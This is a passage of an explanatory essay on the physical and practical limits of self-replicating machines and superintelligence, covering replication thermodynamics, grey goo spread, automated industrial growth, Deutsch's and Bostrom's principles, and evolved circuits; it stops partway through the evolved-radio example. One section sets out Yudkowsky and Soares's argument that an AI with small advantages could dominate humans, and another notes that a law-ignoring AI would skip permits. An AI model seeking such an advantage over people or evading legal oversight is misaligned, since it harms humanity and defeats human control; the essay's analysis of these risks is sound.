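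### The least heat that copying releases

One bacterium in a broth soon becomes two, but nobody has ever seen two become one bacterium and the food that the other was made from. The physicist Jeremy England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, used this one-way character of copying to find the least heat it releases. The laws that govern molecules also work in reverse, and a sequence of molecular events that releases heat Q is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as the same sequence backwards. By averaging over all the ways to get from one replicator to two, England obtained

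q/kT + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ).

The terms are:

- g, the growth rate: how often each replicator makes a copy.
- δ, the decay rate: how often a new copy falls back into exactly the materials it came from. A durable replicator has a low δ.
- q, the average heat released per copy at temperature T.
- Δs, the change in internal order: how much the entropy of the replicator and its materials, in units of k, rises during copying. If copying makes them more orderly, Δs is negative and the heat must be greater.

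England's simplest example is an RNA molecule that copies itself by joining two pieces, with a doubling time of one hour. The joint has a half-life of about four years, or 35,000 times the doubling time, so each copy must release at least ln 35,000 = 10.5 kT of heat if Δs is negligible. The reaction releases about 17 kT. The same joint in DNA has a half-life of some 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 26 kT. This is more than the reaction releases, so DNA could not use it to copy itself this fast.

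The bound limits only the ratio of the copying rate g to the decay rate δ. A replicator that falls apart a thousand times faster can also copy itself a thousand times faster while releasing the same heat per copy, so the bound does not set a minimum doubling time.

Even this ratio is open to dispute. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, points out that the exact reverse of copying starts with two replicators, one of which takes the other apart. Its rate should rise with the square of the population, because two replicators have to meet. If each replicator instead decays at a fixed rate, it must be breaking down in some other way, for example into waste, and that rate need not be related to the heat of copying. This objection to the formula as a general law of growth and decay seems sound. Kolchinsky accepts the more basic inequality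 behind the formula, which relates the heat released in any process to the chance that it reverses. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) also rederives England's starting relation without assuming random motion.

England's estimate for the bacterium *E. coli* uses the more basic inequality. It requires the probability that two cells would turn back into one within one 20-minute division time. Since nobody can measure this, he used the probability of an event that should be more likely, the spontaneous breaking of all 1.6 billion peptide bonds in a cell's proteins, each of which lasts about 600 years in water. He also assumed that the most likely way back to one cell involves two such breakdowns, because a growing cell is very unlikely to pause. This gave a minimum of 42 kT of heat per peptide bond. The measured figure is 220 kT, about five times the minimum.

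That factor is only a rough estimate. In the preprint, England (2012) had modelled the collapse differently and got a minimum of 75 kT per bond, which put the bacterium within a factor of three of the minimum. Both versions leave out the difficulty of turning carbon dioxide back into oxygen and food, so the true minimum is probably higher than either estimate.

England also wrote that the second law might allow *E. coli* to grow much faster while producing the same heat. The cell's own machinery limits its growth more tightly. APS Physics describes a model by Kostinski and Reuveni that links a cell's top growth rate to how fast its ribosomes can make more ribosomes. The proteins of one bacterial ribosome contain about 7,300 amino acids. A ribosome that adds 20 amino acids per second needs about six minutes to make another set of these proteins, even if it makes nothing else.

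### One kilogram that doubles every hour

Living things contain about 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms of carbon. One kilogram of replicators doubling every hour would reach this mass in 49 hours. If nothing stopped them, they would reach the mass of the Earth 33 hours later.

Exponential growth has to end because material is limited and each doubling uses as much of it as all the earlier ones together. If the machines double in number every hour, finding a thousand times more material would extend the growth by only about ten hours. Some replicators would stop sooner. Freitas and Merkle expect machines to wear out after a finite number of copies, or to switch to other work once there are enough of them.

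Energy can run short before material does. According to *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025), a wide variety of single-celled organisms grow by about a ten-thousandth of a gram per joule, or 10⁷ joules per kilogram. If the replicators need the same amount, the 49th doubling takes

(2.8 × 10¹⁴ kg) × (10⁷ J/kg) / (3,600 s) ≈ 8 × 10¹⁷ watts,

which is more than four times all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Demand would pass that level in the 47th hour.

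Replicators that live on sunlight would have to slow down much earlier. Doubling in an hour takes 2,800 watts per kilogram. A sunny place gets about 200 watts per square metre averaged over day and night, and a replicator that converts a fifth of it has 40 watts per square metre to use. It can double in an hour only if it weighs no more than 14 grams per square metre, about as much as a film of water 14 micrometres thick.

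Besides using sunlight, replicators could get energy by feeding on living things. Burning biomass releases roughly 4 × 10⁷ joules per kilogram of carbon, so they could burn a fifth of the carbon and build themselves from the rest. Over the whole planet, this would release 4.4 × 10²¹ joules, enough to warm the atmosphere by about one degree if the heat spread evenly.

In practice, most of the heat would be released where the biomass is. In a forest with 15 kilograms of carbon per square metre, the last doubling would release about 17 kilowatts per square metre for an hour, 17 times as much as midday sunshine. A surface that could lose this heat only by radiation would reach 470 °C, which would destroy anything made of protein but not necessarily a machine made of diamond.

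Distance also slows growth, because replicators in the middle of a patch run out of material and only those at the edge can continue. If a patch spread from one point until it covered the Earth, its edge would have to travel 10,000 kilometres during the last doubling. To keep doubling every hour until they covered the Earth, the replicators would need to scatter all over the planet well in advance.

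### Freitas on replicators that consume the biosphere

Drexler raised the possibility of runaway replicators, or "grey goo", in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) made the first detailed attempt to work out how fast they could spread and consume ecosystems, which is what "ecophagy" means. The limits it lists include how fast the replicators can disperse, their need for energy and particular chemical elements, the heat they give off, and the resistance of living things.

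Freitas assumed that building replicators takes about 100 million joules per kilogram, ten times the figure for bacteria. Biomass doesn't contain enough energy to convert all of itself at that rate. By the figures above, replicators would have to burn 2.5 kilograms of carbon for every kilogram they built, so without another source of energy they could turn less than a third of the biosphere's carbon into copies.

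He calculated that replicators would take around 20 months to finish if they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C, which he considered close to the threshold for immediate detection. Faster ones would run hotter and be easier to find. His estimate of the warming looks too high. Converting 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms over 20 months, using his figure for the energy required, releases about 10¹⁵ watts on average. By the usual calculation for waste heat, this would warm the Earth by around 1.4 °C, even after allowing for water vapour and melting ice. Slow replicators could therefore finish in less than 20 months without warming the planet by more than 4 °C.

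A more serious problem is that whoever released the replicators might not care about detection. In a May 2000 mailing-list discussion that survives in a reply by Michael Lorrey, Hal Finney argued that the 20-month scenario makes no sense because people would notice the replicators at some point anyway. He thought faster growth was more plausible.

By Freitas's energy figure, one kilogram of replicators doubling every hour would give off nearly a gigawatt of heat after 15 hours. That should be easy to see from orbit, but only about 32 hours would remain before the biomass ran out, so detection would help only if a response were ready. Freitas concluded that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted to halt such research, objected that the defence would be too dangerous to use.

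All this assumes that somebody builds a replicator that can survive outdoors and feed itself. Nobody has built one, or even a molecular assembler, which would be easier. In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturers have no reason to try, because systems that do not copy themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing (summarised in Drexler 2004, *You have been 'grey gooed'*). A tool fixed inside a factory can get prepared chemicals, power and instructions from outside. A free-living replicator has to carry equipment for finding food, digesting it and moving around, none of which helps to make a product.

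Their argument suggests that an accident is less likely, but Drexler accepted that physics permits runaway replicators, and someone could build one as a weapon. The argument also does not rule out exponential growth. A factory that makes its own weight in products every hour could make the parts of a second factory in an hour if somebody supplied the chemicals and power.

### Factories that build factories

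Ordinary industry already copies itself in this sense, since steelworks contain steel and machine tools make machine tools. It has never grown very fast because every new factory needs workers. *The industrial explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, considers what would happen if AI and robots did all the work. They describe three stages: AI first directs human workers, then robots run factories that build more robots and factories, and finally nanotechnology takes over. They and Binder both estimate that a fully automated economy using existing methods would double in size about every year.

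Binder gives the details in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts from American government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, along with the machines and buildings it owns. He then replaces each worker with a robot or computing power and calculates the fastest growth possible if the economy reinvests everything it produces. A robot that costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour around the clock pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. With one of his middle sets of assumptions, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.788 per year. It then doubles in

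ln 2 / 0.788 ≈ 0.88 years.

Today's economy grows far more slowly mainly because people consume about four fifths of what it makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder finds that an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

Several objections concern things that robots cannot speed up easily:

- **Mining.** Rapid growth forces miners to use poorer ores. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. This would reduce growth by only about 0.02 per year, because mining is a small part of the economy. Oil is a bigger problem, as building an economy four times the present size would use up most of what is left. Switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.
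- **Construction.** Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Over two years, the steel and machines in an unfinished factory could have more than doubled elsewhere. Even with construction delays included, Binder's economy doubles in well under two years.
- **Chips.** In the comments on his analysis, one reader finds it very plausible that semiconductor production would become the bottleneck, though perhaps only after several doublings. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment and that the economy can start more factories earlier to make up for long delays. He concedes that his tables could hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

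A shortage of a single part can limit robot production. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* reports that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that output had been doubling every six months. Suppliers of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, can support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. At the same pace, production would reach that level in two and a half years, although Epoch AI expects the ceiling to rise. This doubling is not self-copying, because a much larger economy run by people makes the robots. That economy can increase their numbers quickly from a small base for a while.

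Binder's one-year figure also applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, whereas the present one has too many shops and offices and too few machine tools. In his model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. According to a note introducing the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, because the tables are good evidence that materials and machines would allow annual doubling, but not that robots will be able to do every job or that governments will permit such growth.

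### How soon a power supply can repay its own energy

Better technology could shorten the doubling time. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, Binder looks for the shortest time in which a power supply can generate the energy needed to build another like it. If this energy payback time is P, the supply cannot double in less than P × ln 2, even if energy is the only limit on its growth. In his tables, solar power built with current methods has a payback time of about 1.6 years.

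His alternative is a plastic film that weighs 100 grams per square metre and lasts for one year instead of 25. Making a square metre takes 4.1 million joules. At an average output of 40 watts, the film repays this in 1.2 days. Power lines, converters and batteries take more energy than the film:

| Power supply with batteries and 1,000 km of power lines | Days |
|---|---|
| Energy payback time | 10.4 |
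| Shortest doubling time from payback alone | 7.2 |
| Including the factories that make the parts | 13 |
| Including the time to process materials and build those factories | 16 |

The energy needed to make materials can fall much less than the energy needed for computing. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants are within a factor of about two of it. If every material took only its minimum energy, the payback time would still be 3.4 days, about a third of what it is with current processes. An AI chip, by comparison, uses about a million times the Landauer limit.

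The 16-day figure is a calculation for a system that nobody has built. One of the system's battery catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, and known reserves of iodine and caesium would run short at around 100 terawatts, five to six times the world's present power use. The figure also covers only the power supply. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could take longer to copy because their supply chains are longer, but he does not calculate how much longer. He expects nanotechnology to take weeks to double as well if it has to store power overnight and send it across a country. If it did everything locally, energy alone would not rule out doubling in several days.

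### What organisms prove

Many organisms copy themselves faster than any of these industrial systems would:

| System | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in rich broth | 20 minutes | Measured |
| Fastest algae and cyanobacteria | A couple of hours | Measured |
| Minimal solar power supply | 16 days | Calculated, for energy only |
| Humanoid robot production | 6 months | Trend from 2022 to 2025 |
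| Automated economy, 2017 methods | About a year | Calculated |
| Elephants | About 10 years | Measured, in good conditions |

Building bacteria takes 10 million joules per kilogram, close to the 13 million that Binder gives for steel, so low energy use doesn't explain how fast they copy themselves. They are fast partly because they are tiny, so molecules reach every part of them quickly, and partly because the broth supplies prepared food. Algae are better evidence about industry, since they build themselves from sunlight, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals.

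Some organisms double within hours, so no physical law prevents a complete self-copying system from doing so. This does not prove that a system that makes steel beams or computer chips could double as quickly. Binder notes that algae cannot generate electricity, hold a large rigid shape or send energy over long distances. Elephants are large and strong, but they take longer to double than his automated economy.

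A commenter on *The industrial explosion* suggests breeding something like fruit flies, which can double their biomass every one to three days, then merging them into large biological robots by a process like metamorphosis. The robots would then build ordinary mines and factories. No known organism assembles thousands of separate insects into one large working animal, although a caterpillar does rebuild itself as a butterfly. Even if engineers managed it, the factories' own materials and machines would still limit how fast they could be copied.

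## Whether physical law is the only limit

No known law of physics stops a complete industrial system from doubling every few days, but nobody has built one. Anyone who says that physics is the only limit on advanced machines has to get from what the laws permit to what machines will actually do. The argument needs four premises:

1. A machine is a physical system, so only physics and mathematics limit what some possible machine can do.
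2. Living things are far below those limits, so machines have plenty of room to do better.
3. With enough knowledge, someone can achieve anything that the laws permit.
4. Advanced machines would have that knowledge, and the time and resources to use it.

If all four were true, advanced machines could do anything that physics and mathematics allow. The first is true, but we can learn very little from it about any actual machine. The other three are only partly true.

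### Possible machines and actual ones

If no law of nature and no theorem rules out a task, then some possible machine can do it. This is close to true by definition, and it applies equally to people. Physics doesn't rule out a brain that knows every language on Earth, but that possibility doesn't help a person who needs to know French now.

Deutsch would object to listing mathematics as a separate limit. He argues that what a machine can compute depends on physics, because other laws of nature would have made other problems computable. Turing's proof that the halting problem is unsolvable is about an idealised computer, the Turing machine. We can extend it to real devices only by assuming that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process. Genewein and colleagues describe this as a widely accepted conjecture, though Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may involve physics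 that no computer could simulate. No experiment has revealed such physics, so the mathematical limits apply to every machine that anyone knows how to design.

Deutsch conjectures that the laws of physics allow a universal constructor, a programmable machine that can perform every possible task, usually by building a more specialised machine first. This is a stronger claim than that every possible task has some machine that can do it, since one machine might not be able to do them all. If human engineers can write instructions for building something, a robot with human-like hands could presumably follow them. Some tasks might depend on knowledge that only another kind of being could create, but a robot built by those beings could work alongside ours. Deutsch calls this a plausibility argument, not a proof. A universal constructor would also need the right program and materials for each task.

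### How much room living things leave

The gap between living things and the limits depends on what we measure:

| | Living thing | Limit | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per second | 100, for a fast neuron | 10¹⁵, for a switch with one electronvolt of energy | 10¹³ |
| Memory in the mass of a brain | 10¹⁵ bits | 10²⁵ bits, at one per atomic nucleus | 10¹⁰ |
| Bits erased per second on 20 watts | 10¹⁶, for a computer doing a brain's work | 7 × 10²¹, by the Landauer limit | 700,000 |
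| Heat from copying *E. coli*, per peptide bond | 220 kT | 42 kT, by England's estimate | 5 |

A machine cannot reach all of these limits at once. If a computer that erased 10¹⁶ bits per second ran 10¹³ times faster at body temperature, it would have to give off at least 300 megawatts of heat under the Landauer limit.

The energy row is the most disputed, and *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* attacks Yudkowsky for making a similar estimate.

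Nobody can say how many times more efficiently than a brain a machine could learn. Forethought expects machines to learn more efficiently than people, partly because people spend so little of their lives on focused study. That is a good reason to expect some improvement, but the best possible learner is Solomonoff's, which is uncomputable, so nobody knows how far a brain is from it.

Machines could take far faster steps and have far larger memories than living things do, but they have much less room to improve on living things in some other respects. Chaos also limits how much further ahead anyone could forecast the weather.

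### Deutsch's principle

Deutsch's argument that knowledge is enough, which *Travelling at the speed of light* reproduces, is short:

1. Suppose that there were a transformation that no knowledge could ever bring about.
2. Its failure to happen, whatever anyone knew, would be a regularity in nature that experiments could test.
3. Every regularity in nature has an explanation, and the explanation of this one would be a law of nature or would follow from one.
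4. A law of nature therefore forbids the transformation after all.

If the argument works, anything the laws of physics do not forbid is achievable with the right knowledge. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, an interview with Horgan, Deutsch adds that only those laws can permanently block the creation of knowledge, and that all evils, including war, come from a lack of knowledge. He does not predict that people will achieve everything possible, since they may simply never do some of it.

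In this argument, "law" includes any permanent obstacle, whether or not physicists have discovered it, and even the lack of any route from natural materials to the necessary machine. This makes the principle almost true by definition, but it also means we cannot use today's physics to work out which tasks are permitted. Deutsch seems to recognise this, since he writes that the usual approach to physics can rule tasks out but cannot rule them in until somebody has designed a machine that does them. His examples of unsettled disputes include controlled fusion, immortality and Drexler's molecular assemblers, and he thinks such disputes have so far been more about intuition than science. Anyone who argues that enough knowledge would produce assemblers because no known law forbids them is relying on a stronger principle than the one Deutsch defends.

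Finding the right knowledge can also be the hard part of a task. A computer with the correct 256-bit key can decrypt a file in a moment, so decryption is possible. The key is only 64 hexadecimal characters long, but if the cipher has no weakness, finding it would take far more quantum computers than anyone could build.

Some knowledge may be permanently lost. Sophocles wrote over a hundred plays, and only seven survive complete. Any printer could print the others, so physics allows those pages to exist. But if no copy or other trace remains, even a perfect reasoner cannot tell which of the countless possible texts is the right one. Deutsch could reply that recovering a lost text is a different task from printing it, and that physics forbids recovery once every trace has gone. This is a fair reply, but it means that whether a text can be recovered depends on what happened to the scrolls as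 well as on physical law.

Deutsch calls tasks that include gathering everything needed to do them "pharaonic", after the biblical pharaoh who made his slaves find their own materials for bricks. He accepts that whether such tasks are possible depends partly on local conditions. Most questions about what engineers or machines could build are about pharaonic tasks.

### Permitted things without a route

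No animal has evolved steel bones. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) explains that no series of small improvements leads to them, whereas engineers can design steel structures directly. This supports the idea that intelligence can reach designs that a blind process cannot. It also shows that something physically possible can go unrealized for hundreds of millions of years when the only process at work has no way to reach it. Engineers have a similar problem when they need tools that nobody can yet make, as with the missing steps between today's DNA machines and Drexler's factory.

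A task that physical law permits can also require more resources than anyone has. Deutsch gives the example of turning a mass m of hydrogen into a larger mass M of gold, which takes an energy of at least (M − m)c². Making a tonne of gold from one kilogram of hydrogen would take at least 9 × 10¹⁹ joules, or more than ten months of the world's electricity. He presumes that no real machine could get close to this minimum. If a particle accelerator put only a millionth of its energy into making the gold, the task would take about 870,000 years of the world's electricity. In Deutsch's scheme, making the gold with less energy available is a different task, which may be impossible.

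### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom predicts what people will develop, whereas Deutsch's principle is about what they could achieve. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which is that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A possible technology here is one consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

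His main reason is that the order of research should not matter much in the long run. If one generation neglects a technology, general progress in instruments and understanding will eventually make it so easy to develop that even a tiny effort succeeds. He does not insist that the conjecture is strictly true. A weaker version says that people will obtain most of the important capabilities, and he describes two ways in which the full version could fail:

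- A technology might be so difficult that even an indefinitely long effort would not produce it.
- People might be able to develop a technology but never do so, although research continues elsewhere.

The first failure is more likely if research gets harder quickly. Suppose that a technology is 150 advances away, that the first advance takes a year with today's resources, and that each one takes twice as much research as the one before. Forethought's largest estimate is that using the Sun's whole output would provide 32 orders of magnitude more effective compute than today. Even with all of that compute from the start, the 150 advances would take 14 trillion years, about a thousand times the age of the universe. If each advance instead took only 10% more research than the last, 16 million times today's resources would be enough to complete all 150 in a year.

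Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth for a given technology. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between AI's growing contribution to research and the growing effort each advance requires. They warn that it is hard to measure early on which is growing faster.

On the second failure, Bostrom's point about easy routes is a good reason to think that neglect alone will not last. It is less convincing about a technology that governments actively suppress, because an easier route may still be illegal. The conjecture also has no date, and Bostrom notes that people may obtain a capability and never use it. Even if the conjecture is completely true, we cannot use it to predict what a particular machine could do within ten years.

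### Knowledge, time and resources

Genewein and colleagues use "superintelligence" for a system that, on virtually any problem, outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years, and does so at least ten times faster. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of expert work within a year. Such a machine would discover a great deal, but still a finite amount.

More intelligence also helps with some things more than others. Amodei compares it to pilots in an air force, where hiring more achieves little once there are no planes left to fly. He lists five things that could limit the benefits of extra intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, complexity, human constraints and physical law. The outside world is slow partly because cells take time to grow, and partly because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He gives nuclear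 power, supersonic flight and even elevators as examples of technologies that work but have had less effect because of regulation or misplaced fears.

On this view physical law is one limit among several, and usually not the first that a machine would meet.

When experiments must be done one after another, they limit how much faster a project can go, just as the sequential part of a job does in Amdahl's law. Suppose a medical project needs ten rounds of experiments, and each round takes six months in the laboratory and six months of analysis and planning, for a total of ten years. An AI that did the analysis and planning 100 times faster would reduce this to just over five years. If it also planned so well that five rounds were enough, the project would take about two and a half years.

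A machine that is smarter as well as faster can therefore save much more time. This lends some support to a reader's objection in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, the LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay. The reader says Amodei mostly imagines AI at about the level of the best humans, only faster and more numerous, without arguing that progress would stop there. Amodei does expect AI to keep getting smarter, but thinks factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what it achieves.

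Amodei also gives evidence that intelligence is often what biology lacks. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes, even though no experiment had to run that long. He estimates that biologists make about one discovery this important each year, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often.

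Human constraints depend on the machine's behaviour too. Amodei lists them on the assumption that the AI would not want to break laws or harm people. A machine that ignored the law would not have to wait for permits, though people could still try to stop it.

Physical work is another constraint. *The industrial explosion* accepts that AI directing human workers can raise output only until people are working as efficiently as they can, and that raising it further requires building robots.

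### Human and organisational change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of change in society will depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. In medicine, they accept that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but say clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They say the next question is how to make testing faster, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations.

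They cite Amodei's prediction of a century of progress within a few years as an example of "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will overcome all such obstacles. This is a little unfair, because Amodei discusses clinical trials and regulation himself. The two sides mostly disagree about how long the obstacles will last. Amodei describes a future in which, if everything goes right, medicine defeats most diseases within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving.

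The essay makes a plausible case that organisations change slowly, but it announces a new research group and mainly sets out that group's outlook. One of its examples is the resistance to self-driving cars, even though they are safer than human drivers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had argued for treating AI as a normal technology, like electricity and the internet. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that advanced AI would spread slowly, and denies that AI progress has strict speed limits. One reason to doubt slow adoption is that a new company staffed by AI would not have to retrain anyone or persuade managers to change their habits. It would still need customers and, in medicine, patients who agree to join its trials.

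Kapoor and colleagues also question whether AI systems can yet create the necessary knowledge. They see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers and its progress on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents conduct research and write papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. The test covered only those agents, and the researchers plan to repeat it as models improve.

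### When a small advantage is enough

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI strongly superior to humans in only one or two respects might gain a decisive advantage. Their argument does not require advanced machines to get anywhere near the limits of physics. They point out that groups of people, such as the Spanish conquistadors, have often dominated others through fairly small advantages in technology and planning, with no difference in the size or design of their brains.

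The conquest of Mexico is weaker evidence than it first appears, since Hernán Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic killed a large part of the population he was fighting. The general point is still right, because the winner of a contest only has to be better than the loser. A player with a 60% chance of winning each round wins a 101-round match about 98% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares add that small advantages can compound very quickly.

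Their argument therefore survives most of the objections to the four premises. It holds even if Deutsch's principle is false and nobody can build Drexler's factory, so long as machines could outdo people at the things that decide a conflict. For the same reason, it does not support the claim that physics is the only limit. An AI could be dangerous and still have to wait for experiments and build its own factories.

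### Six kinds of limit on superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, state that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They list six kinds of limit. The last column here, which is not in their table, gives ways a machine could work around each limit.

| Kind of limit | Examples | What a machine could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, the Landauer limit, the Bekenstein bound | Choose designs that avoid the cost, such as reversible logic |
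| Real time | Experiments on organisms or economies that nobody can simulate well enough | Run more experiments at once, or improve the simulations |
| Physical manipulation | Building takes time, energy and materials | Make more and better tools |
| Ignorance | Missing knowledge, imprecise measurements, limited control | Measure more, and correct errors as they arise |
| Complexity theory | Problems that take too many steps in the worst case | Accept approximate answers, or use the features of easy cases |
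| Logic | The halting problem, and Gödel's proof that no workable set of axioms settles every question in arithmetic | Solve particular cases |

Physics, complexity theory and logic set limits that hold for every machine, though some of those from complexity theory remain unproved. The other three kinds of limit depend largely on a machine's equipment, information and available time.

According to the table's caption, these limits do not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. For example, no known law of physics forbids a cure for ageing, but we can't infer from this whether anyone could find one or how long it would take.

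Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* recommends estimating how much time or what resources an AI would need to develop a given technology, and observes that almost nobody does this. For an ageing treatment, the estimate would have to include the time it takes to find out whether the treatment works. Amodei points out that even if researchers doubled the human lifespan within ten years, they might not know it by then.

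## Why the abilities of such machines are hard to anticipate

Estimates of that kind are rare partly because they depend on methods that nobody has found yet. The limits on computing are little help, because they only rule things out. The Landauer limit, for example, restricts how many bits a computer can erase on a given power supply. There are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible programs one kilobyte long, and the limit applies equally to one that plays chess, one that designs an antenna, and the vast majority that do nothing useful. To predict what the computer will achieve, we would need to know which of these programs somebody will find. Even then, the program's behavior might be hard to foresee.

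### A predictable winner with unpredictable moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* recounts that the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that writers face this problem whenever they imagine a mind greater than their own.

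If you could predict the move that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, would make in any position, you could play those moves yourself and be at least as good at chess as Deep Blue. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore cannot predict some of its moves. They can still predict the obvious ones, such as recapturing a queen. They could also predict all of them by running a copy of the program, which is why Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to prediction without a machine's help.

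When a chess program is stronger than we are, the outcome of a game is much easier to predict than the program's moves. Chess ratings forecast results without any information about moves. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the points. As we become more confident that a program is stronger than we are, we become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty.

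Predicting a machine's next move is separate from predicting whether it will win. Suppose the chess computer Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and an observer with no idea which it will choose gives each a 5% chance. A second program picks its moves at random with those same odds. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks terrible, the observer should suspect that the move is better than it looks, whereas the same move from the random player is probably a blunder.

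This confidence about the outcome depends on knowing the program's goal and how well it has done before. A win must also be possible. A careful child can always draw at noughts and crosses, so no machine can beat that child. A chess program left with only its king cannot win, however good it is. If a machine is asked to cure ageing within ten years, there is no record of similar attempts to judge by, and nobody knows whether it can be done in that time.

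### Programs with no known shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that some processes can be predicted only by running them. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after many steps with much less work than carrying out all the steps.

His best-known examples are rows of black and white cells. The first row is white except for one black cell, and a rule determines each new row from the one above. Under Rule 90, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells diagonally above it is black. Drawing a million rows takes about a trillion cell updates, but you can find the colour of any single cell in the millionth row by comparing two numbers of about 20 binary digits.

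Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A new cell is black if exactly one of two conditions holds: the cell above and to its left is black, or at least one of the cells directly above and above to the right is black. The column below the starting cell looks random, and Wolfram used it to generate random numbers. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth cell in that column always takes at least about n steps.

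The main evidence that a particular system is irreducible is usually that nobody has found a shortcut. Kolmogorov's conjecture about multiplication had similar evidence behind it, and Karatsuba disproved it within a week. The case is much stronger for programs in general, because Turing proved that no method can always determine whether a program will stop.

Computational irreducibility applies only to some questions about a system. Anyone can predict that the Rule 30 pattern will never widen by more than one cell on each side per row, or that July in Paris will be warmer than January. Where irreducibility does apply, people can still run the program to see what happens, but predicting the result in detail may take as much work as running it. If the program deals with customers or laboratory equipment, a realistic test must include them too.

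### A circuit that needed disconnected parts

Forecasts can also fail because the forecaster's model leaves out some of the physics. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a search that used such physics. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting five volts for one and zero volts for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells and connections software can reset. The circuit could use 100 of the cells but no clock or other timing component. Each cell responds in under five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

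Instead of designing the circuit, Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a search loosely modelled on natural selection:

1. Begin with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each of which sets up all 100 cells.
2. Load each string onto the real chip and play it five half-second bursts of each tone. Score it by how much its average output voltage differs between the tones.
3. Keep the best string. Make 49 new ones by combining parts of the better strings and changing two or three bits in each.
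4. Repeat for 5,000 generations.

This took two to three weeks and tested about 250,000 of the 7 × 10⁵⁴¹ possible circuits. None of the first 50 showed any ability. By about generation 4,100, the output switched cleanly between zero and five volts when the tone changed.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. The circuit needed only 32 of them. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when they were held constant. The output of one cell was not connected to anything, but holding it constant badly damaged performance. He suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields. Digital designers normally suppress such effects so that they can treat each cell as a simple piece of logic.

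The circuit had adapted to the conditions of the experiment. It worked over the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7%. It regained a perfect score after another 100 generations.

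### An oscillator that was really a radio

*The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search with an even less expected result. Layzell was trying to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Oscillators normally use a capacitor for timing, but his had only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Randomly connected transistors rarely oscillate, so he also gave points for any strong output, even noise, to get the search started.

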